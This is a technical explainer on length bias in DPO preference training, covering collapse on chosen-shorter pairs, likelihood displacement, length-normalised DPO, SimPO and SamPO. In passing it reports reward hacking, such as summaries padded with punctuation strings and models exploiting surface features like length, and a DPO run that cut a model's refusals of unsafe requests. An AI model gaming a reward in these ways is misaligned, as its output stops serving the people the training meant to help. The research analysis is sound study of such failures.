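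If the model learns a reward that falls by c with each token, its loss on a pair is −log σ(c · (T_l − T_w)), where T_w and T_l are the token counts of the chosen and rejected responses. When every chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, raising c always lowers the loss, so no finite value is best. As c grows, the optimal model for that reward concentrates on ever shorter answers. The full dataset also contains pairs whose chosen response is longer, and a large c raises the loss on those pairs.

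Yamamoto and Kawahara used DPO to train a model to answer questions about documents it had already trained on, with reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own, longer answers as the rejected ones. About two-thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference answers on the facts. Accuracy didn't improve, and outputs shrank to 15 words. With the sampling correction they shrank to 2 words, so equalising token counts doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning brevity.

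Brevity would explain only part of the loss on IFEval. Short answers fail instructions that set a minimum length, but a short, fluent answer can easily satisfy others, such as avoiding commas, so a score of 6.00 suggests that many answers were empty or garbled. The collapsed model still scored 34.50 on GSM8K, even though a model of this size usually has to write out its reasoning to do well there. The eight worked examples in each GSM8K prompt may have kept it writing in steps. The 4.3-point loss on PiQA is also hard to attribute to short answers, because the model doesn't write answers on that benchmark.

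Training can avoid collapse even when the shorter response is always preferred. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) tested this rule on reasoning models, using pairs of responses sampled from the model being trained and ignoring whether they were correct. It reports that answers became about 30% to 60% shorter without a significant loss of accuracy. The training used SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities instead, so the result is only weak evidence about DPO.

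Lu and colleagues' averages point the same way when arranged by dataset and loss:

| Training pairs | DPO, unequal token counts | Corrected, equal token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Chosen always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Mixed | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Length perfectly predicted which response was chosen in four of these runs, and the token counts were unequal in three, but only one run collapsed. A good explanation has to account for why collapse requires both conditions and why it happens only when the chosen response is shorter.

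### A shortcut that lowers both likelihoods

Training may collapse because the implicit reward is a sum of token log-ratios, which lets DPO fit chosen-shorter pairs by making the tokens of both responses less probable, without learning anything about quality. If every log-ratio is −0.1 and β is 0.1, a pair with 100 chosen and 300 rejected tokens has a margin Δ of 2, which reduces σ(−Δ) from 0.5 to 0.12.

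When the chosen response is longer, the equivalent shortcut is to make the tokens of both responses more probable. This resembles supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses, and probably does little harm because many of the rejected responses are decent answers too. When the chosen response is shorter, the shortcut moves probability from these responses to text outside the dataset, which may be poor.

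In the mixed dataset, a uniform shift improves the fit to one kind of pair and worsens the fit to the other. When both responses have the same number of tokens, the shift doesn't change the margin. The shortcut therefore accounts for all six runs in the table, but it is an inference from the loss, and Lu and colleagues don't report the log-ratios that would confirm it.

The gradient shows how training could get there. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters by k · (g_w − g_l), where k is the learning rate multiplied by β · σ(−Δ). The log-probabilities then change by approximately:

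change in log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ k · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ k · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The difference between the two log-probabilities grows by k · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less probable whenever g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently larger. A longer rejected response tends to meet this condition because its gradient is a sum of more terms.

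The next table gives the changes for three pairs, in units of 10,000k. These values hold if every token contributes a gradient of size 1, the token gradients within a response all point the same way, and the gradients of the two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

| Lengths, chosen/rejected | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in the difference |
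|---|---|---|---|
| 300/100 | +7.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| 200/200 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| 100/300 | −0.5 | −7.5 | +7.0 |

Both responses become less probable in the pair where the chosen response is shorter, and more probable in the pair where it is longer. If the loss uses only 100 tokens of the long rejected response, the changes in the last row become +0.5 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, so the chosen response gains probability again.

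These assumptions exaggerate the effect of length. If the gradient terms within a response pointed in unrelated directions, a chosen response a third as long as the rejected one would lose probability only at a cosine similarity above 0.58, compared with 0.33 in the aligned case. In real training, the optimiser also rescales each step, and updates from one pair affect the responses in other pairs.

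### Evidence from likelihood displacement

Several groups have seen the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also decreases. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

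Displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training, can occur with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. Since both answers were the same length, displacement doesn't require a difference in length.

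For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. It uses the hidden embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents the text so far at each position. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. If every pair of embeddings had the same positive inner product q, the score would be q · T_w · (T_l − T_w), which is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. In practice the inner products vary, but over 99% of those that Razin and colleagues computed for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback were positive. They noticed that the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, and the chosen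 response was often longer in low-scoring pairs.

They then tested the score by training models with DPO on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose in the subsets with low scores and fell in those with higher scores, with the largest falls at the highest scores. The order was the same for every model they tried. A subset containing only pairs whose chosen response is shorter should therefore include many of the pairs that cause the most displacement.

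It is less certain that displacement causes the collapse. Razin and colleagues didn't divide the data by length or measure benchmark scores in this test, and they consider displacement often benign in general instruction training. But it reversed the intended effect when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both responses were usually refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall.

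Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, also attribute DPO's instability to the interaction between the chosen and rejected responses. They argue that the gradient for the rejected response comes to dominate, and training then mainly suppresses rejected responses and no longer steers the chosen ones. Because the two responses share many tokens and patterns, the probability of the chosen response also falls, and probability spreads to unseen responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise reports a shift towards responses outside the training distribution.

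Part of Yan and colleagues' derivation has the same flaw as Liu and colleagues'. Yan and colleagues find that the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, but this growth cancels in a real update.

Yan and colleagues' experiments don't depend on that step. In a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the probability of the chosen responses rose early in training and then fell, while the probability of the unseen responses increased. This took many passes over the same few examples, and they expect a weaker effect in real language models.

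They also tested how the source of the training data affected Baichuan2-13B on maths problems. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the model's answers. DPO raised this to 37.1% when the model had written both responses in each pair, but lowered it to 26.8% when it had written neither. A version with 33 billion parameters improved in both cases, so the damage isn't inevitable. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models, which may have made Tulu2-13B more vulnerable.

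Displacement probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. Long rejected responses produce a large margin quickly, and the pair then loses most of its influence on training. With β at 0.1, σ(−Δ) falls to 0.05 once the summed log-ratios differ by 30. If the chosen response's probability hasn't changed, a rejected response of 300 tokens reaches this difference with an average log-ratio of only −0.1, or a drop of about 10% in each token's probability. A drop of this size, spread evenly across the tokens, is unlikely to ruin a model's output.

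If displacement did cause the collapse, it must have been concentrated on particular tokens, such as those that begin or end an answer. The token that ends a response is a plausible candidate. Yamamoto and Kawahara leave this token out of the reward in their own method, which reverses the preference in pairs whose rejected answer is correct. When they included it, training made the model less likely to end its answers, and it began to repeat itself endlessly.

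Reasoning models provide a closer comparison. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of two models without making it less accurate. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 9,967 maths problems and used a short correct one as the chosen solution. The rejected solution was either incorrect and longer, or correct but at least 1.5 times as long, with at least five more steps. Here too, length alone was enough to tell the chosen solution from the rejected one in every pair. They report that reasoning performance declined under both DPO and SimPO, and attribute this to the coupling between the chosen and rejected gradients.

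Adding a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards a high likelihood for the chosen solution solved the problem. With this term, the larger model improved from 54.8% to 58.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, and its correct solutions shrank from an average of 7,346 tokens to 5,688. This is consistent with a falling chosen likelihood having caused the decline, but the extra term is also ordinary supervised training on good solutions, which could have helped in other ways. The decline under SimPO also complicates this explanation, because SimPO averages over tokens and so removes the direct advantage of a longer rejected response.

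### Controls that could separate the explanations

No other group appears to have published a replication of the subset experiment, so the evidence for the collapse comes from one model and one dataset. The easiest evidence to add would be the length of the collapsed model's answers, along with some examples. Very short but sensible answers would suggest that the model had learned to be brief, while empty or garbled text would suggest that probability had moved to poor responses. Recording the log-ratios of the training pairs would show whether the chosen responses had become less probable. Reporting the test margin separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would show how much of the margin's fall came from the mix of lengths.

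Training on pairs with equally long responses would remove the length label, the distorted margin and the extra gradient terms. This would show whether a DPO run of this size is stable without them, though it couldn't separate their effects. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly released model, describes a related intervention in which length control during DPO made answers substantially shorter but reduced performance somewhat.

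The two subsets may also differ in the quality of their chosen responses, since a short response that beat a longer one may be better or worse than the average chosen response. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. Researchers could use UltraFeedback's ratings to select subsets of equal quality. To control for size, they could also train on a mixed subset of 27,000 pairs and use it in place of the whole dataset as the comparison.

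The sampling correction changes the margin, and therefore the weight of each pair, but it also equalises the number of gradient terms from the two responses. A more direct test would separate these effects by computing the weight from the corrected margin while keeping the full gradient, then doing the reverse. If a distorted margin causes the collapse, correcting the weight alone should prevent it. If the extra gradient terms from the long rejected response cause it, the model should still collapse until the gradient is corrected too.

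## How does averaging over tokens correct the bias?

Averaging divides each response's summed log-ratios by its length, so a response no longer gains or loses reward just by having more tokens. The correction is simple and several open training recipes use it, but it shrinks the margin by a factor of about the response length, so developers have to compensate with a much larger β or an extra scaling factor. The averaged loss also doesn't follow from DPO's objective. Researchers have since found a different objective that leads to it, but the optimal model for that objective isn't neutral towards length.

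### The averaged margin

Let a and b again be the mean token log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response. The averaged margin is:

Δ_avg = β · [(sum of the log-ratios of y_w) / T_w − (sum of the log-ratios of y_l) / T_l] = β · (a − b)

Neither response's length appears in the result. If training makes every token of both responses less probable by the same factor, a and b fall by the same amount and the margin doesn't change. Averaging therefore removes the shortcut that probably caused the collapse, in which DPO fits pairs with a shorter chosen response by lowering both likelihoods.

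The gradient for one pair becomes:

∇L = −β · σ(−Δ_avg) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) / T_w − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) / T_l)

In DPO, every token in a pair has the same coefficient. Averaging divides each token's coefficient by the length of its response, so if the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 300, each chosen token counts three times as much as each rejected token. The longer response therefore no longer dominates the update because it has more tokens.

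Averaging also gives short rejected responses more influence, which can lower the probability of longer chosen responses. In the earlier case, where token gradients within a response point in unrelated directions, a chosen response a third as long as the rejected one lost probability under DPO once the cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients exceeded 0.58. Averaging prevents that loss, but a chosen response three times as long as the rejected one then loses probability above the same threshold. If the token gradients within each response all point the same way, averaging prevents the loss for both kinds of pair.

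Averaging also works best when the log-ratios are spread evenly over a response, and they usually aren't. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO-trained versions and found that the KL divergence between each model and its trained version was largest at the early positions and gradually declined. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training raises the log-ratios of the first 50 tokens by 0.1 each and leaves the rest unchanged. The sum is then 5 for any response of at least 50 tokens, but the mean falls with length, from 0.05 at 100 tokens to 0.017 at 300.

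### Restoring the scale

The next table compares the margins for mean log-ratios of +0.05 (chosen) and +0.02 (rejected). The last column adds a scaling factor proposed by Lu and colleagues.

| Lengths, chosen/rejected | Sum, β = 0.1 | Mean, β = 0.1 | Mean, β = 10 | Rescaled mean, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/100 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 300/100 | 1.3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 100/300 | −0.1 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
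| 300/300 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With β at 0.1, the averaged margin is tiny. This needn't slow training, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change in the size of the gradient. The problem is that the weight σ(−Δ), which should shrink once the model has learned a pair, barely does. It falls to 0.05 only at a margin of 3, which with β at 0.1 requires a gap of 30 between a and b. The average chosen token would have to gain about ten trillion times as much probability, relative to the reference model, as the average rejected token. No pair comes close to this, so every pair keeps almost its full weight, much as in unlikelihood training.

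A larger β can offset the smaller margin that averaging produces. If both responses have T tokens, the averaged margin equals DPO's when the β used with averaging is T times DPO's. A β of 0.1 in DPO corresponds to 10 for responses of 100 tokens and to 30 for responses of 300. Many recipes that average use a β of 5, which at 300 tokens is equivalent to only 0.017 in DPO. By that measure, they hold the model much less tightly to its reference than DPO's usual setting does.

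Lu and colleagues instead multiply the averaged margin by the mean length of the two responses. This variant, called DPO-SANorm, has the margin:

Δ_SANorm = β · (a − b) · (T_w + T_l) / 2

Averaging over tokens keeps the first of the two terms in the DPO margin described earlier and removes the second, which depended on the difference in length. When both responses are the same length, the loss is identical to DPO's, so β can keep its usual value.

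But the total length matters again. In the table, the rescaled margin is 0.6 at both 300/100 and 100/300, and only 0.3 at 100/100. It no longer matters which response is longer, but pairs with more text have larger margins, so their weights fall sooner. This would be reasonable if every token were a separate piece of evidence, because a steady advantage over 300 tokens would then be more convincing than the same advantage over 100. But the labels record one judgment per pair, and it isn't clear that judges are more certain about long pairs.

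Lu and colleagues chose sampling for their main method because they think averaging loses the variation among tokens. This is a weak reason to prefer sampling, since DPO's ordinary sum also reduces all the tokens of a response to one number.

### Does the averaged loss solve a stated problem?

The sum in DPO follows from the KL penalty, which involves the log-probability of a whole response. Dividing by length breaks this derivation.

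A team mostly at the AI company Cohere supplied a new one. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, define an averaging operator F, which turns one distribution over responses into another:

Fπ(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/T) / Z_F(x)

Here T is the length of y, and Z_F(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Before this normalisation, the new probability of a response is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and its log is the average log-probability per token. Let O be the step in DPO's derivation that turns a reference model into the optimal model for a reward r. Ordinary DPO assumes that the trained model is Oπ_ref. Grinsztajn and colleagues propose this instead:

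π = F⁻¹ O F π_ref

The procedure averages the reference model, applies the reward and then undoes the averaging. Applying F to both sides gives Fπ = O F π_ref, and taking logs and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = (β / T) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) combines the normalising constants and cancels as it does in DPO, which leaves β · (a − b).

The paper's formula for F⁻¹ is wrong, but the derivation is sound and the error doesn't affect the loss. The formula raises each probability to the power T and normalises. If a one-token response and a two-token response each have a probability of 0.5, applying F and then this formula returns 0.55 and 0.45. The correct inverse multiplies the probabilities by a suitable constant before raising them to the power T.

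A bigger reservation is that the averaged reference model has no natural meaning, which makes it a strange thing to stay close to. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, but the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities doesn't shrink to match, so F moves almost all the probability to responses of the maximum length, most of them gibberish. F⁻¹ reverses this, so the final model can still write normal text.

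A more intuitive objective leads to nearly the same loss. Suppose the penalty applies to drift per token instead of total drift, so that training maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − (β / T) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives a margin of β · (a − b) + β · (1/T_w − 1/T_l). When β is 5 and the preferred and rejected responses are 100 and 300 tokens long, the extra term is about 0.03, which makes little difference to the pair's weight.

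In the solution that Grinsztajn and colleagues propose, the optimal model has this form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(T · (r(x, y) − C(x)) / β)

The constant C(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The per-token penalty gives the same form, apart from a constant factor. In both, length multiplies the reward. If two responses have equal rewards above C(x), the longer one gets a much larger boost, because a per-token penalty penalises the same total drift less in a longer response.

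Averaging can lengthen answers even when the judges don't care about length. Suppose the reference model writes answers of 100 and 300 tokens equally often, and half the answers of each length are good. Good answers have a reward of 0.5 and bad ones −0.5, so judges choose the good one 73% of the time. The optimal model for DPO's own objective, which sums over tokens, still writes both lengths equally often, so its answers average 200 tokens. With the averaged reward and β at 5, 66% of the optimal model's answers have 300 tokens, and the average rises to 231. Real training stops well short of the optimum, though, and distorted margins may matter more at that stage.

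Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment is compatible with both effects. They trained Llama2-7B to summarise the Reddit posts in TL;DR, using a separate reward model to label the pairs and score the results. They compared DPO and IPO, a variant with a squared loss, with averaged versions of each. The averaged versions produced shorter summaries at first but reached a greater peak length by the end of the second epoch. Over the first epoch and a half, they also achieved higher rewards for a given length.

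Some of the late growth was reward hacking, with summaries that ended in strings of punctuation. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that averaging made this worse, although the longest such string in their printed examples comes from plain DPO. The late growth therefore doesn't clearly show that averaging favours length.

Their settings do support the rule for converting β. The appendix lists the best values as 0.1 for DPO and 3 for averaged DPO, and as 0.01 for IPO and 0.3 for averaged IPO. Both increases are thirtyfold, although the paper's main text says that averaging worked best with β at ten times its original value. Responses in TL;DR average 35 to 38 tokens, so the rule gives a β of about 3.7 for averaged DPO, and 3 was the closest value they tried.

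### SimPO

SimPO combines averaging with two other changes. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token. They also subtract a target margin γ, so the margin in the loss becomes:

Δ_SimPO = β · (mean log-probability of y_w − mean log-probability of y_l) − γ

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" argues that training should use average log-probability per token, because models generate text roughly according to that measure. DPO's reward often ranks responses differently. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO also removes the reference model, which cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%.

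With a target margin of γ, a pair keeps at least half of its maximum weight until the difference in rewards reaches γ. In one setting, β was 2 and γ was 1.6, so the average log-probabilities had to differ by 0.8 to reach the margin. At that difference, the chosen response's typical token is 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's. Raising γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly but lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, and the win rate eventually fell.

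Meng and colleagues tested averaging and the target margin separately by removing one at a time. In the table, "Base" is a Mistral 7B model that they put through SFT and then trained on UltraFeedback. "Instruct" is the developer's tuned version, which they then trained on pairs of its own responses. Answer lengths are apparently in characters for AlpacaEval 2 and in tokens for Arena-Hard.

| Model | Version | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Length, AlpacaEval 2 | Length, Arena-Hard |
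|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 1,868 | 699 |
| Base | No averaging | 11.9% | 9.4% | 2,345 | 851 |
| Base | No target margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | – | – |
| Instruct | SimPO | 32.1% | 21.0% | 2,193 | 539 |
| Instruct | No averaging | 19.1% | 16.3% | 2,067 | 679 |
| Instruct | No target margin | 30.9% | 20.5% | – | – |

Averaging over tokens mattered more than the target margin in both models, and the models wrote long, repetitive text without averaging. Averaging shortened answers by 18% to 21% in three of the four comparisons and lengthened them by 6% in the fourth.

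The ablation overstates how much DPO needs averaging, because SimPO has no reference model. Without averaging, SimPO's reward is a sum of log-probabilities, which are negative, so each token lowers it. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response sums to −50 and a 300-token response to −150. If the short response was chosen, the pair already has a large margin and contributes almost nothing to training. If the long response was chosen, training has to raise its probability by a large factor. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

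In DPO, the reference model's probabilities offset most of this difference. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

Meng and colleagues also ran a more direct test by averaging the log-ratios in DPO itself. This raised the Base model's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost to SimPO's level, but lowered the Instruct model's from 26.8% to 21.7%. They point out that chosen responses were much longer than rejected ones in the Base data, but similar in length in the Instruct data. That explains why averaging didn't help the Instruct model, but not why its win rate fell by five points. When lengths are similar, averaging acts much like a change in β, so a poorly matched β is one possible cause.

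Averaging does not guarantee short answers. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's for three of the four models that Meng and colleagues trained. They consider this harmless because, they say, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was consistently higher than its raw win rate. But for the Mistral Instruct model it was lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%.

*REFA* (2024), a paper on alignment without a reference model, describes a "second-order problem" that remains after length normalisation. One likely source is that later tokens are easier to predict. Shao and colleagues found that token probabilities rise along a response and reach about 0.9. If the first 100 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 and all later tokens −0.2, the average is −0.5 for a response of 100 tokens and −0.3 for one of 300. When β is 2, this gives the longer response an advantage of 0.4.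 Averaging log-ratios avoids most of this advantage, because the later tokens are also easier for the reference model to predict.

### Length-normalised DPO in open training recipes

DPO with averaged log-ratios is usually called length-normalised DPO. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data and methods, introduced it to open recipes. The institute's *OLMo* (2024) used DPO with β at 0.1 for three epochs. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) switched to the averaged loss after comparing several options on UltraFeedback, using an early SFT model as the starting point. The scores below are averages over *Tulu 3*'s benchmarks.

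| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
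| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

*Tulu 3* concludes that length-normalised DPO performed best, and it was the only method to beat the SFT model. But the developers ran it with six settings and plain DPO with one. With plain DPO's learning rate and number of epochs, the averaged loss scored between 8.4 points lower and 0.5 points higher than plain DPO, depending on β. Its best run trained for one epoch, which the developers didn't try with plain DPO. The comparison shows that the averaged loss can work well after tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

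The four runs that differ only in β fit the conversion rule. Scores rose steadily from 46.8 at a β of 2 to 55.7 at a β of 15. For responses of 300 tokens, these β values are equivalent to about 0.007 and 0.05 in DPO, so even the largest was a looser constraint than DPO's usual 0.1. Training for one epoch or at a lower learning rate also limits drift, which may be why a β of 5 was enough in the two best runs.

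The final recipe used a β of 5 and one epoch for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The stated reason for averaging is that people and models both tend to prefer long answers, but averaging does not remove any such preference from the labels.

Other papers have since adopted the setting, often without retuning β. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used the averaged loss with β at 5 and searched only over learning rates and batch sizes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a β of 5 for seven open models and 0.5 for the smallest, OLMo-2-1B. It incorrectly describes the original DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized". That objective sums over tokens, and the paper's own configuration has to select the averaged loss explicitly.

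The setting is still in use in 2026. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains OLMo 2 7B on its official preference data with the averaged loss and β at 5, but uses the summed loss for its standard DPO setting. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B with a β of only 0.5. It averages the loss because the model could otherwise fit the 447 pairs about style "on length alone". At this β the pair weights barely shrink, so the main restraint probably comes from the short 180-step run and an added SFT term, which keeps the chosen responses likely.

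*Olmo 3* notes that its unfiltered preference data favour longer responses. Length control during DPO initially lowered the model's performance, but it ended up stronger after the reinforcement learning that followed, which also progressed more reliably.

A model trained with an averaged loss can still learn to favour a length or style that predicts the label. This is a particular risk with the preference data that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed as a cheap option. Developers take a larger model's response as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, without asking a judge. With pairs from two small Qwen models, DPO raised the average score of the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B from 57.2 to 63.4.

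Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how far this approach generalises. They used length-normalised DPO throughout, citing its better results and its effect on length bias. Their concern is that two fixed models differ in habits such as formatting and length, and these habits reveal which response is the chosen one. If the larger model shows some feature in a fraction p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction p_r, that feature alone predicts the label with an accuracy of:

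1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

For example, if 80% of the larger model's responses exceed 200 tokens but only 30% of the smaller model's do, checking this threshold alone identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce the bias.

Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original data, which has responses from many models and labels from a judge, raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on data from single pairs of models lowered that score by 0.1 points on average. Curci and colleagues attribute the gap to training dynamics consistent with reward hacking on surface features. They didn't repeat the runs with the summed loss, so averaging over tokens may have limited the damage without preventing it. Drawing responses from more than two models, still without a judge, partly closed the gap for most of the models they tested.

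## How does sampling equal numbers of tokens correct the bias?

Sampling makes both responses in a pair contribute the same number of tokens to the reward margin. It randomly selects as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has. On average, the result equals the margin between the responses' per-token average rewards, multiplied by the shorter response's length, so sampling corrects the bias in nearly the same way as averaging. The random selection also adds noise to the margin, and there is little sign that the noise helps. Truncating the longer response to the shorter one's length equalises the counts without adding noise, and it did slightly better than sampling in a direct comparison.

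### The SamPO algorithm

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, changes only how DPO computes the margin. For each training pair, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained model and the reference model over both complete responses and compute every token log-ratio.
2. Set T_m to the smaller of the two lengths, T_w and T_l.
3. Draw T_m different tokens at random from the longer response, all with equal probability, and keep every token of the shorter one.
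4. Add up the selected log-ratios of each response and multiply the difference between the sums by β to get Δ.
5. Apply the usual DPO loss, −log σ(Δ).

Sampling drops some tokens' log-ratios from the sum, but the model still processes the whole response. The log-ratio of the 250th token, for example, depends on the 249 tokens before it, whether or not they are sampled. SamPO therefore saves no computation, and Lu and colleagues report that the sampling step adds a small overhead. SamPO adds no setting to tune.

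A poster by Lu and colleagues writes out the gradient, in which the same T_m tokens determine both the weight of the pair and the direction of the update:

∇L = −β · σ(−Δ) · (sum of ∇ log π_θ over the selected tokens of y_w − the same sum for y_l)

Each training step directly changes the probabilities of only the sampled tokens. If a new sample is drawn every epoch and one response is three times as long as the other in its pair, each token in the longer response has a one-in-three chance of being sampled in a given epoch and about a 70% chance of being sampled at least once in three epochs.

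The Canberra pair from earlier is small enough to list every possible draw. The chosen response, "The capital is Canberra", has four tokens and the rejected one has three, so each draw leaves out one token from the chosen response.

| Token left out | Sum for the chosen response | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| capital | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| is | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| Canberra | 0.223 | 0.092 |

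Plain DPO gives a margin of 0.161. The four sampled margins average 0.138, because each includes the reward from only three of the chosen response's four tokens. One of the four draws omits the only word that makes the answer correct, so that word has no influence on the update.

### How sampling relates to averaging

Let a and b again be the mean token log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. A random draw of T_m tokens has an expected sum of T_m times the response's mean, and the shorter response has exactly that sum because all its tokens count. The expected margin is therefore:

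average of Δ_SamPO = β · (a − b) · min(T_w, T_l)

This is the averaged margin multiplied by the shorter length. Lu and colleagues also tested DPO-SANorm, which multiplies the averaged margin by the mean of the two lengths instead. The next table uses the same mean log-ratios as before, +0.05 for the chosen response and +0.02 for the rejected one, with β at 0.1.

| Lengths, chosen/rejected | DPO | Rescaled mean | SamPO, on average |
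|---|---|---|---|
| 100/100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 300/100 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100/300 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 300/300 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With SamPO, lengthening only one of the responses doesn't change the expected margin, but lengthening both still does, because the shorter length also grows. When the two lengths are equal, SamPO selects every token and is identical to DPO, so β can keep its usual value.

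SamPO equalises the token counts in every draw, not only on average, so it also blocks the shortcut that probably caused the collapse on pairs whose chosen response is shorter.

The difference in scale may help explain why Tulu2-13B gave much shorter answers with rescaled averaging than with sampling. For a 300/100 pair, the rescaled mean gives the margin that SamPO would give with β doubled. Park and colleagues found that larger values of β shorten answers, so the difference in length may arise mainly because rescaled averaging keeps the model closer to the reference model.

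### How large is the sampling noise?

The noise depends on how much the log-ratios vary within the longer response. If that response has T tokens and the standard deviation of their log-ratios is s, the sampled margin has a standard deviation of:

β · s · √(T_m · (T − T_m) / (T − 1))

If a draw takes 100 tokens from 300, with s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation of the margin is about 0.41, larger than the expected margin of 0.3 in the table. If the sampled margins follow a normal distribution, 23% of draws give a negative margin for a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

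This noise has a limited effect on training. A margin one standard deviation above or below its expected value changes the pair's weight σ(−Δ) from 0.43 to 0.33 or 0.53, a change of about a quarter. Lu and colleagues' settings for Tulu2-13B also imply 128 pairs per training step, and averaging over that many independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of 11.

At the first step of training, every log-ratio is zero, so all draws give the same margin, although they still select different tokens for the gradient. The noise in the margin then grows as training changes some tokens' log-ratios more than others. For pairs of nearly equal length, the noise stays small because each draw leaves out only a few tokens.

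### Does the noise carry useful information?

Lu and colleagues objected that averaging "vanishes the variance feature among tokens", but sampling doesn't preserve that variation in a usable form either.

Two responses of 300 tokens can have the same mean log-ratio of 0.03 but different spreads. If every token in the first has a log-ratio of 0.03, any sample of 100 tokens sums to 3. If half the tokens in the second have a log-ratio of 0.53 and half have −0.47, the sum still averages 3 but has a standard deviation of about 4.1. The loss receives only the sum, and a sum of 7 could come from a response that is better throughout or from a lucky sample.

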